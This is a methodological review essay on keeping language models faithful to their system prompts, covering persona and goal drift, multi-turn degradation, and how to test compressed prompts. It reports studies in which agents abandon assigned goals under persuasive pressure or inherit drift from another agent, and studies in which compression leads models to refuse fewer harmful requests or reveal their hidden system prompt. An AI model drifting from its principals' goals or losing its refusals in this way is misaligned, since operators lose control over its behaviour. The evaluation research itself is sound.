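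All five differences from the control were statistically significant, but none of the methods eliminated drift. When Leins and colleagues analysed the milder persona separately, the two reminder arms no longer differed significantly from the control. Overall, reinjection outperformed the reminder by 0.28 points per checkpoint. Triggered text did no better on average than scheduled text, although it was inserted at least as often.

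The percentages cover only the decline after checkpoint 2. The arm with behaviour-specific instructions lost 7.7 points in all, but only about 1.6 points after that checkpoint (five intervals at 0.32). It lost the other six before any instruction could have had an effect. Over the whole conversation it lost 61% less than the control, which is a large difference but smaller than the 87% for the period after checkpoint 2.

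### Did the reminders slow the decline or interrupt it?

With reinjection on the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals that contained a reinjection and fell by 5.2 across those that did not. The reminder arm showed a similar pattern, falling by 0.6 across intervals with a reminder and 4.8 across those without. These differences are exaggerated because the intervals without added text include the steep early fall. Even so, they suggest that much of the benefit wore off quickly.

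A follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. Leins and colleagues ran 200 more conversations with five reinjections, one after each checkpoint from 2 to 6. At checkpoint 6, the average score was 4.6 points higher than on the original schedule, which had no reinjection just before that checkpoint. At checkpoint 7, after a reinjection on both schedules, the averages were 13.6 and 13.2, so the two extra reinjections had almost no lasting effect. The follow-up conversations came from separate runs, so small differences mean little.

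A temporary lift after each reinjection can flatten the fitted line without slowing the underlying decline. On the fixed schedule, the lifted checkpoints are 3, 5 and 7, which include the last point on the line but not the first. If each reinjection raised the score by three to five points and the lift then vanished completely, that alone would make the line flatter by 0.26 to 0.43 points per checkpoint, about a third to a half of the 0.83-point gain. A developer can still benefit from a temporary lift by repeating the text often enough. But to claim that reminders slow the underlying decline, researchers should also measure scores a fixed distance after the last reminder.

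Comparing the scores just before and just after a triggered reminder can also overstate the reminder's effect. A low score triggers the reminder, and some low scores are low by chance, so the next score would tend to be higher even without a reminder. Leins and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole trajectories with the control.

### Why the 87% is hard to interpret

Leins and colleagues' experiment had no placebo reminder, so the interruption itself may explain a small part of each gain. The difference in results between reinjection and the short reminder is some evidence that content matters, but the short reminder mentions the persona, so it isn't a neutral control.

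The arms also received different numbers of interventions. The fixed schedules had three, while the triggered arms had a median of five for reminders, four for reinjections and three for behaviour-specific instructions, so extra interventions can't explain why the specific instructions did best. An instruction that works makes the next trigger less likely, so the low number of interventions in that arm is not evidence of efficiency.

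A more serious problem is that the same scale guided the correction and measured the outcome. The correcting model received a table showing which of the 18 symptoms had faded and could prompt the student to show those, and the judges then rated the same 18. If restlessness had dropped, the student could mention tapping a pencil and score higher without being a more convincing person. Scoring the conversations with a different ADHD measure, or having people who know the condition score them, would show whether the improvement extends beyond the questionnaire.

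The winning method also combined recent context, item ratings, a freshly written instruction and a second model. No arm tested these one at a time, or gave specific instructions on a fixed schedule. A useful extra arm would give the correcting model the persona and the latest turns but no ratings. If that arm did as well as the full method, the ratings would be unnecessary.

A falling score also may not mean that the model was losing the role. Someone telling a friend about a bad day may list most of their difficulties at the start and then answer questions about one of them, such as homework. A judge who sees four messages about homework will find fewer symptoms there. Human conversations on the same topic, rated in the same way, would show how much decline is normal. This objection doesn't affect the comparison between arms, because such a decline was equally possible in all of them.

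### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at an equilibrium instead of growing without limit. They measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between each model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation and the original goal. The paraphrase measure that Yang and colleagues used also includes a KL term.

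In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points for eight turns while the user asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers with fixed goals who were shopping or booking flights. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated without rising steadily.

To estimate the equilibrium, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

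Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise.

The expected change is zero when D = −a/b, which is the equilibrium, D*. They interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back. But rearranging the equation without the noise gives

Dₜ₊₁ − D* = (1 + b)(Dₜ − D*).

If b is −0.3, 70% of any deviation remains at the next turn, which would be a gradual pull back toward the average. If b is −1, none remains, and the scores are noise around a constant average. The estimates for Llama-3.1-70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44, so each deviation would reverse direction and grow by 44% instead of shrinking. The data therefore support a flat average over a short conversation, but not a restoring force.

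The evidence on reminders is similar. In the customer task, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge's rating of how well the customer kept to its goal and profile rose by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale. These are averages over all turns, so they measure the overall level rather than change over the conversation. The control's scores stayed flat or improved slightly, so there was no decline for the reminders to slow. Dongre and colleagues also report that reminders consistently lowered the estimated equilibrium, but in their results it rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B.

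A flat divergence doesn't prove that the model kept to its task, either. GPT-4.1 read the same growing conversation, so if both models drifted in the same way, the distance between them would not change. A judge that checks each reply against the written goal is a better guide, and Dongre and colleagues used one.

### Agents under pressure to change goals

Studies of agents measure drift in actions instead of conversation. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had a model manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set its goal as either maximising profits or minimising emissions, and no share served both goals. Over 30 steps, the model received emails and news stories containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct orders to switch.

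The drift score is a difference from a run without this pressure:

drift = share of budget in suitable shares without pressure − the same share with pressure.

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the score is the difference, 0.2. Arike and colleagues calculated this score for 20 pairs of runs. They set negative values to zero before averaging, so chance differences can only push the average up, and a score slightly above zero is weak evidence of drift.

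They also compared two system prompts. The weak prompt only stated the goal. The strong prompt also told the agent to treat this as its only goal, spend its whole budget on it, and ignore the other goal. With the weak prompt, the four models' drift scores ended between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. The strong prompt lowered them significantly in every case. This is good evidence that a prompt can protect a goal, because the models drifted under the weak prompt. However, some of the improvement may have come from the instruction to spend the whole budget, since the score counts unspent money as drift.

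Menon and colleagues found signs of this problem when they repeated the experiment with newer models. Some agents stated the right goal but still scored above zero, apparently because the prompt did not make clear that they should also sell the shares they already held. Saying so explicitly made a large difference to GPT-5-mini and little to most of the others. Their score used the current portfolio, so old shares counted against an agent until it sold them:

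drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable shares − unsuitable shares) / total budget.

A portfolio with 75% in suitable shares and 25% in unsuitable ones scores 0.25.

The newer models resisted ordinary pressure but were less reliable when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had each model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. Each model had ten runs, all starting from the same history, so the result shows that a model can inherit drift, but not how often this would happen with other histories. In a second setting, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well.

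### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of these studies found a steady decline, one found that the average stayed level, and another found almost no drift, but they addressed different questions.

| Study | Late behaviour compared with | What the conversation did | Result without added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Written instruction | Two chatbots talked, each with its own instructions | Adherence fell within eight rounds |
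| Leins and colleagues | First four turns | A friend asked about the school day | Symptoms faded through all 28 turns |
| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1 on the same conversation | Customer tasks, or requests that conflicted with the rules | Divergence stayed level |
| Arike and colleagues | The same agent without pressure | Messages argued for another goal | All four models drifted |
| Menon and colleagues | Written goal | Much the same pressure, with a stronger prompt | Newer models hardly drifted |

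The anchor explains some of the disagreement. A student whose symptoms fade could still stay at a constant distance from GPT-4.1 if GPT-4.1 would have let them fade too. Leins and colleagues suggest another reason: an assistant in a booking task keeps asking about dates and flights, which brings the customer back to the goal, while the friend in their own experiment never mentioned the persona. Their experiment did not test this explanation.

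The results also conflict less than the word "equilibrium" suggests. The control's score in Leins and colleagues' experiment fell quickly and then more slowly, as if approaching a floor. It was still falling at turn 28, when it averaged 7.6 out of 54. In a longer conversation it might have levelled off, but only after most of the persona had disappeared.

Newer models may explain the difference between the two agent studies, but not the whole pattern, because Leins and colleagues used models from 2026 and still found a large decline. An explicit goal with a checkable action is probably easier to keep to than a manner of speaking.

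### Many turns, or different words?

A late reply is farther from the system prompt than an early one, and its context also contains new information, the model's earlier answers and different wording of the task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes a control that separates some of these differences.

Laban and colleagues took complete instructions for tasks such as programming and school mathematics and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the other facts over later turns. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so a worse result could be due to the new wording rather than the multiple turns. They therefore also gave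 the model all the pieces as a list in one message.

The main experiment covered 15 models, 600 instructions and more than 200,000 conversations. When models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their performance with the original instruction. Performance fell by 39% on average when they received the pieces one at a time. The table shows the scores of two models on four of the tasks, including two arms in which the user repeated information.

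| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

GPT-4o lost 33.9 points in total, 2.1 from rewording and 31.8 from spreading the pieces over several turns. Separating these two effects required the single-message arm.

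In the arm shown in the fourth row, the last message contains every piece, just as the single message does, but GPT-4o still scored 14.3 points lower. The only difference was the conversation before that message. Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models that answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on those first answers.

In a smaller test on 31 instructions, the loss appeared as soon as an instruction was split into two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. The loss is therefore not drift in the sense of a role that slowly fades. Having the user repeat the earlier pieces at every turn recovered only 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o mini's.

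Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation and argue that the models don't lose any ability. The simulated user never corrects a wrong guess, so the model reasonably takes silence as agreement. They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. That is true of the early turns, but by the last turn the user has normally supplied every piece. Missing information therefore can't explain a wrong final answer, although misreading the user's silence still could. Their remedy is to have a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, which is consistent with the single-message result whichever explanation is right.

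Arike and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. In one version of their experiment, the agent pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to reducing emissions, and most models drifted more after a longer profit phase. When they replaced that phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use its trading tools and so gets the worst score without favouring either goal.

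The tutoring company can use the same approach to find out why its tutor gives away more answers late in a session. It can ask the same question after several different conversation histories, keeping the role prompt fixed.

| What comes between the role prompt and the question | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The tutor handles this question badly even without a history |
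| Filler as long as a real session | Length alone is harmful |
| The facts from a real session in one message | The information or its wording is the problem |
| A real session in which the tutor never gave away an answer | Many turns are harmful even with good examples |
| A real session in which the tutor gave away several answers | If only this history does harm, the tutor is copying its own mistakes |

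If only the last history causes trouble, a reminder every ten exchanges may be the wrong remedy. The company could instead start a new conversation after a mistake, give the tutor a short summary of the student's work, and test that against the reminders.

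## How can one show that a shortened prompt does the same work?

The tutoring company's engineer cut the role prompt from 2,000 tokens to 200 and says the short version works just as well. Similar scores for the two prompts don't show this, because the tutor might score nearly as high with no instructions, or with any 200 tokens from the original. The company already has three of the six arms it needs: the full prompt, the shortened prompt and no instructions.

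| Arm | What the tutor model receives | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | A 200-token summary of the role prompt in plain English | Whether the engineer's method beats simply writing less |
| Truncation | The first 200 tokens of the original | Whether the opening alone is enough |
| Random deletion | Rules picked at random from the original until they fill 200 tokens | Whether it matters which parts remain |

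Comparing the shortened prompt with an ordinary summary matters most when someone claims that a special shortening technique works, such as turning sentences into symbols. If a plain summary of the same length does as well, the technique adds nothing.

Truncation keeps only the start of the original prompt. If the role prompt opens with the tutor's name and manner, its first 200 tokens may not mention hints. Random deletion avoids this, but a single draw could keep the most important rule by luck, so the company should make several draws. It should also delete whole rules instead of single words, because a text with nine tenths of its words missing is barely readable and almost any other short prompt would outperform it.

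The prompts in the short arms should all have the same number of tokens, as counted by the tested model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Word counts can mislead because a symbol or an unusual abbreviation often takes several tokens. If the engineer tried many short drafts, the best one should be tested on problems that weren't used to choose it, like any other tuned prompt.

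### How much of the effect remains?

Suppose the tutor holds back the answer in 92% of sessions with the full prompt, 90% with the short one and 80% with no instructions. The short prompt keeps 98% of the score, but the retained effect is

(90 − 80) / (92 − 80) = 10 / 12 = 83%.

If the tutor scored 89% with no instructions, the retained effect would be only 1 / 3, or 33%.

The retained effect becomes unreliable when the full prompt has little effect, because the calculation divides by a small and uncertain number. With 500 independent sessions in each arm, the 12-point effect has a 95% interval from about 8 to 16 points. The 3-point effect has an interval from −0.6 to 6.6, so the company couldn't be sure that the full prompt works, and the retained effect would be meaningless. Testing on problems where the full prompt makes a clear difference avoids this.

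### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the engineer runs 50 sessions with each prompt. The tutor holds back the answer in 46 sessions with the full prompt and 41 with the short one. The p-value is 0.13, so the engineer reports no significant difference. But the test was too small to rule out a large loss. The short prompt did 10 percentage points worse, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 23 points worse to 3 points better.

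A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that the short prompt is good enough. Before the experiment, the company chooses a margin δ, the largest loss it would accept. The short prompt passes only if the whole 95% interval for

S(short) − S(full)

lies above −δ. With a margin of 5 points, the engineer's result fails by a long way. A small or noisy experiment widens the interval and makes passing harder, so there is no longer any advantage in running too few sessions.

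The company has to choose the margin before the test. Otherwise, someone who sees that the loss could be as large as 6 points can decide that 7 is acceptable. If both prompts really score 90%, the shortened prompt needs about 560 independent sessions per arm to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 3,500 with a margin of 2. Giving both arms the same problems reduces the number of sessions needed.

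A margin can also be too wide to show that the shortened prompt works as well as the full one. If the tutor scores 92% with the full prompt and 89% with no instructions, deleting the whole prompt lowers the score by only 3 points, so with enough sessions an empty prompt would pass a test with a 5-point margin.

It is therefore better to state the margin as a share of the full prompt's effect. If f is the smallest share that the company would accept, the short prompt passes when the whole interval for

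S(short) − f × S(full) − (1 − f) × S(no instructions)

lies above zero. This asks the same question as the retained effect without dividing by anything. Medical researchers use the same approach in trials that compare a new drug with both an established drug and a placebo.

In the example with scores of 92, 90 and 80, and 500 sessions per arm, the result for f = 0.5 is 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 7.4. For f = 0.8 it is 0.4 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 3.7. The company could say that the short prompt keeps at least half of the effect, but not that it keeps at least 80%, even though its best estimate is 83%.

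### Small cuts to a 36,336-token prompt

Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026), in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, come closest to properly testing whether a shortened prompt does the same work. They are at the delivery company DoorDash, and their agent answers merchants' questions about topics such as sales and payouts. Its 36,336-token prompt consists of a system prompt, instructions for ten skills and descriptions of its tools. Because the live business data kept changing, they froze the data behind each test case so that every version of the prompt was tested on the same task.

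The optimiser GEPA repeatedly rewrote the prompt, using the agent's failures on 302 training cases. The best version was chosen on another 99 cases and then compared with the original prompt on 196 held-out cases, with five runs of each case. GEPA ran separately for each of three models.

| Model | Tokens removed | Change in score on held-out cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | +11.8 points | +7.3 to +16.4 |
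| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4% | +1.6 points | −0.1 to +3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | +0.6 points | −0.7 to +2.1 |

Vashisht and colleagues report no detectable change in quality for Gemini and GPT, but the intervals support the stronger claim that an average loss of more than 0.7 points is unlikely. Both shortened prompts would therefore have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point. They fixed no such margin for the held-out test, but one point is strict enough that this hardly matters here.

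The cuts were small partly because the optimiser's scoring was designed to give length very little weight. Removing 2,769 tokens, as the optimiser did for Claude, improved the score by about 0.00003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so length could only break ties between equally correct prompts.

The experiment compared only the original prompt with the winning one. Deleting 5% of the prompt at random might also have done no harm, in which case the careful rewriting was unnecessary. Claude's gain doesn't show that shorter prompts work better, because the optimiser was responding to failures and may have repaired faulty instructions while it shortened the text. Running the same optimiser without a reward for brevity would separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of the shortening.

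An average score can hide the loss of a rule that few cases test. If a rule matters in only two of 196 cases, deleting it lowers the average by at most about one point. Vashisht and colleagues therefore gave a score of zero to any version that broke a mandatory rule or fell more than two points below the original on any one skill.

A single check may not be enough to catch a harmful deletion. In one near miss, a draft deleted the rule specifying which store ID to send to the agent's tools. The check on individual skills rejected that draft, but a later one inherited the deletion and passed because none of the cases sampled for that round needed the rule. Another check searched for the rule's wording and missed the deletion because a second copy remained elsewhere in the prompt. Only a separate diagnostic run revealed that the score on sales questions had dropped from 0.90 to zero. Vashisht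 and colleagues expect the mandatory-rule check to catch such cases because it tests every version for compliance instead of searching for the text.

### Replacing instructions with symbols

Prompts can be cut much further if they don't have to be written in sentences. Van Gassen (2026), in *Semantic Compression of LLM Instructions via Symbolic Metalanguages*, tested a notation called MetaGlyph, which replaces prose instructions with mathematical symbols. A request for mammals that are pets but not birds becomes ∈(mammal) ∩ ∈(pet) ∩ ¬(bird), followed by ⇒ select. The prompt doesn't explain the symbols, on the assumption that models already know them from their training data.

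The test covered eight models and four kinds of task: selecting items, extracting risks from reports, applying several constraints at once, and following if-then rules. Symbols made the prompts 62% to 81% shorter. But van Gassen measured length by counting pieces of text separated by spaces, so "∈(mammal)" counted as one token. Most tokenizers would split it into several, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

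The main measure for each symbol was operator fidelity, the share of cases in which it had its intended effect.

| Model | Membership (∈) | Both conditions (∩) | If-then (⇒) | Transformation (→) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 36.0% | 0% | 98.1% | 0% |
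| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.9% | 2.7% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 91.3% | 21.4% | – | 0% |

The GPT-5.2 data are incomplete because van Gassen ran out of API credit. Even without that model, the results are very uneven. Kimi K2 nearly always followed the if-then symbol, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. All eight models scored zero on the transformation symbol, which may reflect the scoring as much as the symbol. The study reports no fidelity figures for the prose instructions, so we can't tell how much of each shortfall comes from the symbols and how much from the difficulty of the task.

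A second measure was how often symbols and prose produced identical outputs. The outputs matched 75% of the time for Gemini on selection and 62% for Qwen on extraction, but less than 10% of the time in 27 of the 32 combinations of model and task.

The study compared prose instructions, MetaGlyph, and a control with MetaGlyph's layout and length but meaningless symbols such as ⊙. This control is a sensible placebo. Its outputs never matched those from the prose instructions in any model, while MetaGlyph's matched 75% of the time in Gemini's best case. Van Gassen concludes that models respond to the meaning of MetaGlyph's symbols and not just to text that looks mathematical.

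However, the match rate between outputs is a poor measure of whether instructions worked. Kimi K2 got every selection task right with symbols and 90.8% right with prose, so both prompts produced right answers on 90.8% of the tasks. Yet the outputs matched on only 8% of the tasks. Two right answers could evidently count as different, perhaps because of their format. A match rate of zero in the control therefore doesn't prove that the answers under meaningless symbols were wrong. Accuracy scores for all three arms would show how well each prompt worked.

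The MetaGlyph study lacks the comparisons that a compression claim needs most. It had no arm without instructions, so nobody can calculate how much of the prose prompts' effect the symbols retained. It also didn't test truncated prompts, prompts with words deleted at random, or short plain prompts. A short plain prompt would have been easy to add, since the paper sums up one selection task as "select mammals that are pets but not birds". The prose prompts for selection averaged 215 words, so much of the saving may have come from leaving out unnecessary words, which plain English can do too. The results support the narrow conclusion that particular symbols carry meaning for some models on some tasks. For most of the models tested, they are evidence against replacing prose instructions with MetaGlyph.

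### Rewriting documents in fewer tokens

Two other notations shorten the documents a model reads rather than its instructions. A shortened document is easier to test, because a researcher can ask questions about the original and check whether the model can answer them from the short version.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Telegraph English*, used a language model to rewrite passages as short lines of capitalised words and about 40 symbols, with one fact on each line. They compared the rewrites with the original text and with the output of LLMLingua-2, which deletes the tokens a small trained model rates least important. They tested models on 4,081 multiple-choice questions about main points and 801 about fine details, and GPT-4o-mini answered both sets.

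| Text that GPT-4o-mini read | Main points | Fine details |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% | 93.8% |
| Telegraph English | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| LLMLingua-2, keeping half of the tokens | 94.6% | 82.0% |

Deleting tokens until a prompt reaches a fixed length is a useful control. Telegraph English beat a method that does this, LLMLingua-2, in every test, but the shortened prompts weren't equally long. The abstract gives a reduction of roughly 50%, but the average in the results is 41.5%. Telegraph English therefore kept about 58% of the tokens, while LLMLingua-2 kept 50%. The abstract also reports an advantage of up to 11 points at matched compression, but that figure comes from a comparison with a version of LLMLingua-2 that kept only a third of the tokens. At the closest available lengths, the advantage was 0.1 to 3.2 points, and the extra text could account for some or all of it.

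These accuracy figures should also be compared with what the model could score without the passage. Random guessing among four answers gives 25% accuracy. On fine details, GPT-4o-mini kept 90% of its original accuracy with Telegraph English but 86% of its advantage over guessing. Models can often beat guessing without reading the passage, because they know something about the subject or can rule out unlikely options. If GPT-4o-mini would have scored 50% that way, Telegraph English preserved 78% of the improvement that came from reading the original passage. Arbuzov and colleagues did not test the model without the passage, so the true value is unknown.

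Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, told models that the shortened text did not have to be readable by people. The output, which they call BabelTele, mixes languages, symbols and emojis. They report that it kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

The BabelTele experiment included a control that MetaGlyph and Telegraph English lacked, an ordinary summary in natural language. It also tested several lengths rather than one, using 2,128 questions about long texts and 2,586 about meetings. Under strong compression, accuracy fell faster with summaries and LLMLingua-2 than with BabelTele. BabelTele's advantage was clear for the meetings and more modest for the long texts. This is reasonable evidence that the notation has an effect beyond that of an ordinary summary.

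The result depends on which model writes the compressed text and which one reads it. In a test with 214 questions, DeepSeek scored 94.4% with the original documents, 90.2% with versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and 69.6% with versions compressed by Kimi. If 25% is the floor, the compressed versions retained 94% and 64% of the originals' effect. Zhu and colleagues did not keep the compressed texts the same length across writers. In a related test, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 95%, so some writers may do better just because they keep more.

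Another disadvantage of BabelTele for steering prompts is that human readers answered fewer questions correctly from it than from the originals. If the company stored its tutoring rules in this form, a teacher could no longer spot a missing rule by reading the prompt.

### Counting the tokens that come out

People usually shorten prompts to save money, but a shorter prompt can raise the total cost if it leads to longer replies. Providers charge for output as well as input, and an output token often costs about five times as much as an input token.

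In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words such as "the", "of" and "to" from the questions in five standard tests. They then gave the shortened questions to several models, including four commercial ones.

| Model | Change in total cost | Extra output tokens per question | Input tokens saved per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | 12.9 | 15.7 |
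| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | 0.1 | 15.3 |

Three of the four models became more expensive, and accuracy fell. Asking the models to answer tersely worked much better, cutting the average cost of three of the four by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, partly because many questions needed only a letter or a yes or no.

The questions in these tests were short, so there was little input to save. Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, give a formula for how much longer the replies can become before the saving disappears:

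largest affordable growth factor = 1 + (1 − r) × (I / O) / ρ.

Here r is the share of the input that remains, I and O are the original numbers of input and output tokens, and ρ is the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token. If half of the input remains, O is twice I, and ρ is 5, the factor is 1.05, so replies that grow by more than 5% cancel the saving.

The tutor is in a better position because its prompt is long and its replies are short. Cutting 1,800 input tokens from each turn saves the cost of 360 output tokens, so an average reply of 150 tokens could grow to 510 before the company lost money. But many providers charge much less for a prompt they have stored from an earlier request. At a tenth of the normal price, the same cut would save the cost of only 36 output tokens, and replies could grow by just 24%. The actual limit is lower in both cases because every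 reply becomes part of the input for all later turns.

Johnson and Lee also ran a randomised trial on instructions from a system that coordinates several agents. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and assigned the instructions to an uncompressed control or one of five kinds of compression, with about 60 successful runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in each arm. Keeping half of each instruction lowered the average cost by 27.9%, while keeping a fifth raised it by 1.8%. They conclude that compression saves money only when it is moderate.

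Their own figures suggest instead that nearly all of the 27.9% saving came from shorter replies. In the arm that kept a fifth of the input, replies were only 3% longer than in the control. For that increase to outweigh an 80% cut in input, the input can have been only 1% or 2% of the total cost, so halving it would save about 1% at most. The shorter instructions may have caused the shorter replies, or the halved arm may have had fewer very expensive runs by chance, which is quite possible with 60 runs. Shorter replies could also mean that the agents did less of the task. The trial measured how similar the replies were to each other, which doesn't show whether the work was complete.

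Johnson (2026), in *Compression Method Matters*, suggests that replies grow longer when shortening removes important parts of the prompt. The study truncated programming and mathematics problems to the first 30% of their words and introduced "instruction survival", a weighted share of the important parts that remain. One set of programming problems begins with a general request to write a Python function, so truncation keeps the request but removes the task. On these problems, DeepSeek's average reply grew from 18 tokens to 1,020, and its success rate fell from 56% to 2%. On another set, where the code comes first, replies grew from 25 tokens to 131.

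Johnson's numbers are not reliable, though it makes sense that a model would write at length when it has to guess the task. Johnson capped replies at 1,024 tokens. They averaged 1,020.4, so the standard deviation could not exceed about 61, yet the reported value is 98.7. GPT-4o-mini still solved 75% of the problems from which truncation had supposedly removed the task, which should be almost impossible. The survival scores also rest on assumed weights and don't follow the study's own definition, which counts a part only if all of it remains. In the code-first problems, the important part takes up the first 12 tokens and truncation keeps at most 10, so the score should be zero, not the reported 0.72.

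For the tutor, the company should record the cost of whole sessions in every arm, including any hidden reasoning that the provider charges for. Zhu and colleagues found that models generally wrote more reasoning as compression became stronger, whatever the compression method. The company should also count the cost of producing the short version. The instructions for writing Telegraph English run to 430 lines, so rewriting a document in it saves money only if models will read the result many times.

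### The same meaning, but different behaviour

A shortened prompt can keep the general meaning of the original and still change what the model does. Suppose a tutor's role prompt says not to give the answer until the student has tried the problem, and the short version says only not to give the answer. Most people would call that a fair summary, but a tutor that follows it will withhold the answer even from a student who has tried and failed.

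Qualifiers of this kind are easy to lose. Telegraph English shortened a deadline of 30 calendar days after written notice to "30D-AFTER-NOTICE", which no longer shows whether the days are calendar days or business days. *KEEP-BENCH* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested for such losses with 4,102 cases in which a summary had to keep every piece of evidence needed for a question. Some of the evidence was a condition on another fact, and some was a view supported by only one sentence. The best open model, Gemma-4-31B, kept everything in 66.8% of cases, and the better of two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in 61.6%.

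These models shortened the text to between a twelfth and a thirtieth of its length, so milder compression would probably lose less. Correct answers can also hide lost information because, as Man and colleagues point out, a model may answer from its own knowledge after the evidence has gone. Similarly, a tutor model may still withhold answers to easy problems by default after the rule has disappeared from its prompt, then give them away when a student begs.

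Replies can also change in other ways while staying correct. When Adeyemi and colleagues told six models to answer tersely, about half of the replies were correct but no longer matched the meaning of the model's normal reply. Some of this difference is intended, since terse replies leave out explanations. But explaining is the main part of a tutor's job, and a score based only on correct mathematics would not show that the explanations were gone.

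Evidence about one form of compression doesn't automatically apply to another, because "compression" can refer to very different changes.

| Method | What changes | What the model works from |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | A person or a model writes a shorter prompt | Fewer words |
| Learned compression | A trained network turns the text into a set of vectors | Vectors in place of words |
| Cache compression | Software discards some of the intermediate results that the model stored while reading the prompt | An incomplete record of the full prompt |
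| Rules in code | A program enforces some of the rules | A shorter prompt, with outside checks |

All the studies so far in this section used shorter text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, instead studied learned compression. They found that four small open models refused fewer harmful requests after compression, even though the compressed form preserved the content of the requests. This doesn't show that a shorter written prompt would have the same effect, because written words reach the model in the form it was trained on.

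Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* that cache compression affects some instructions in a prompt more than others. In one test, models kept following most of their system prompt but ignored the rule against revealing it. This happens because of which stored results the software discards, so the finding is weak evidence about rewritten prompts. With either method, though, a good average score can hide an instruction that the model no longer follows. The company should therefore write test cases for each of the tutor's rules, including its exceptions, and apply a margin to each important rule as well as to the average.

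Moving rules into code is a different intervention from shortening text. In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) remove from the prompt rules that a program can check, and have outside software enforce them using a record of which steps are complete. The tutoring company could do something similar by having a program count the student's attempts and block any reply that contains the answer before the first one. This would shorten the prompt and make the rule more secure, but the program would be enforcing the rule, not the remaining text. To find out whether the deleted sentences still mattered, the company would need to run both the full and short prompts with the same program in place.

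## How is fidelity scored, and when can the score be trusted?

So far, we have taken the fidelity score S as given in every comparison. The method used to score a forty-exchange conversation can determine whether a prompt appears to work. The company could use any of five instruments to score the tutor.

| Instrument | How it would score the tutor | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | A program searches each reply for the final answer | A hint so detailed that it leaves the student nothing to do |
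| Multiple-choice question | The tutor picks between a reply with a hint and a reply with the answer | What the tutor writes when nobody supplies the options |
| Self-report questionnaire | The tutor rates how strongly it agrees that it lets students try first | Whether it does let them |
| Rating of open conversation | A person or a judge model reads the session and rates it | Anything the session gave the tutor no occasion to show |
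| Record of actions | A log shows when the tutor opens an answer key | Whether the tutor was able to do anything else |

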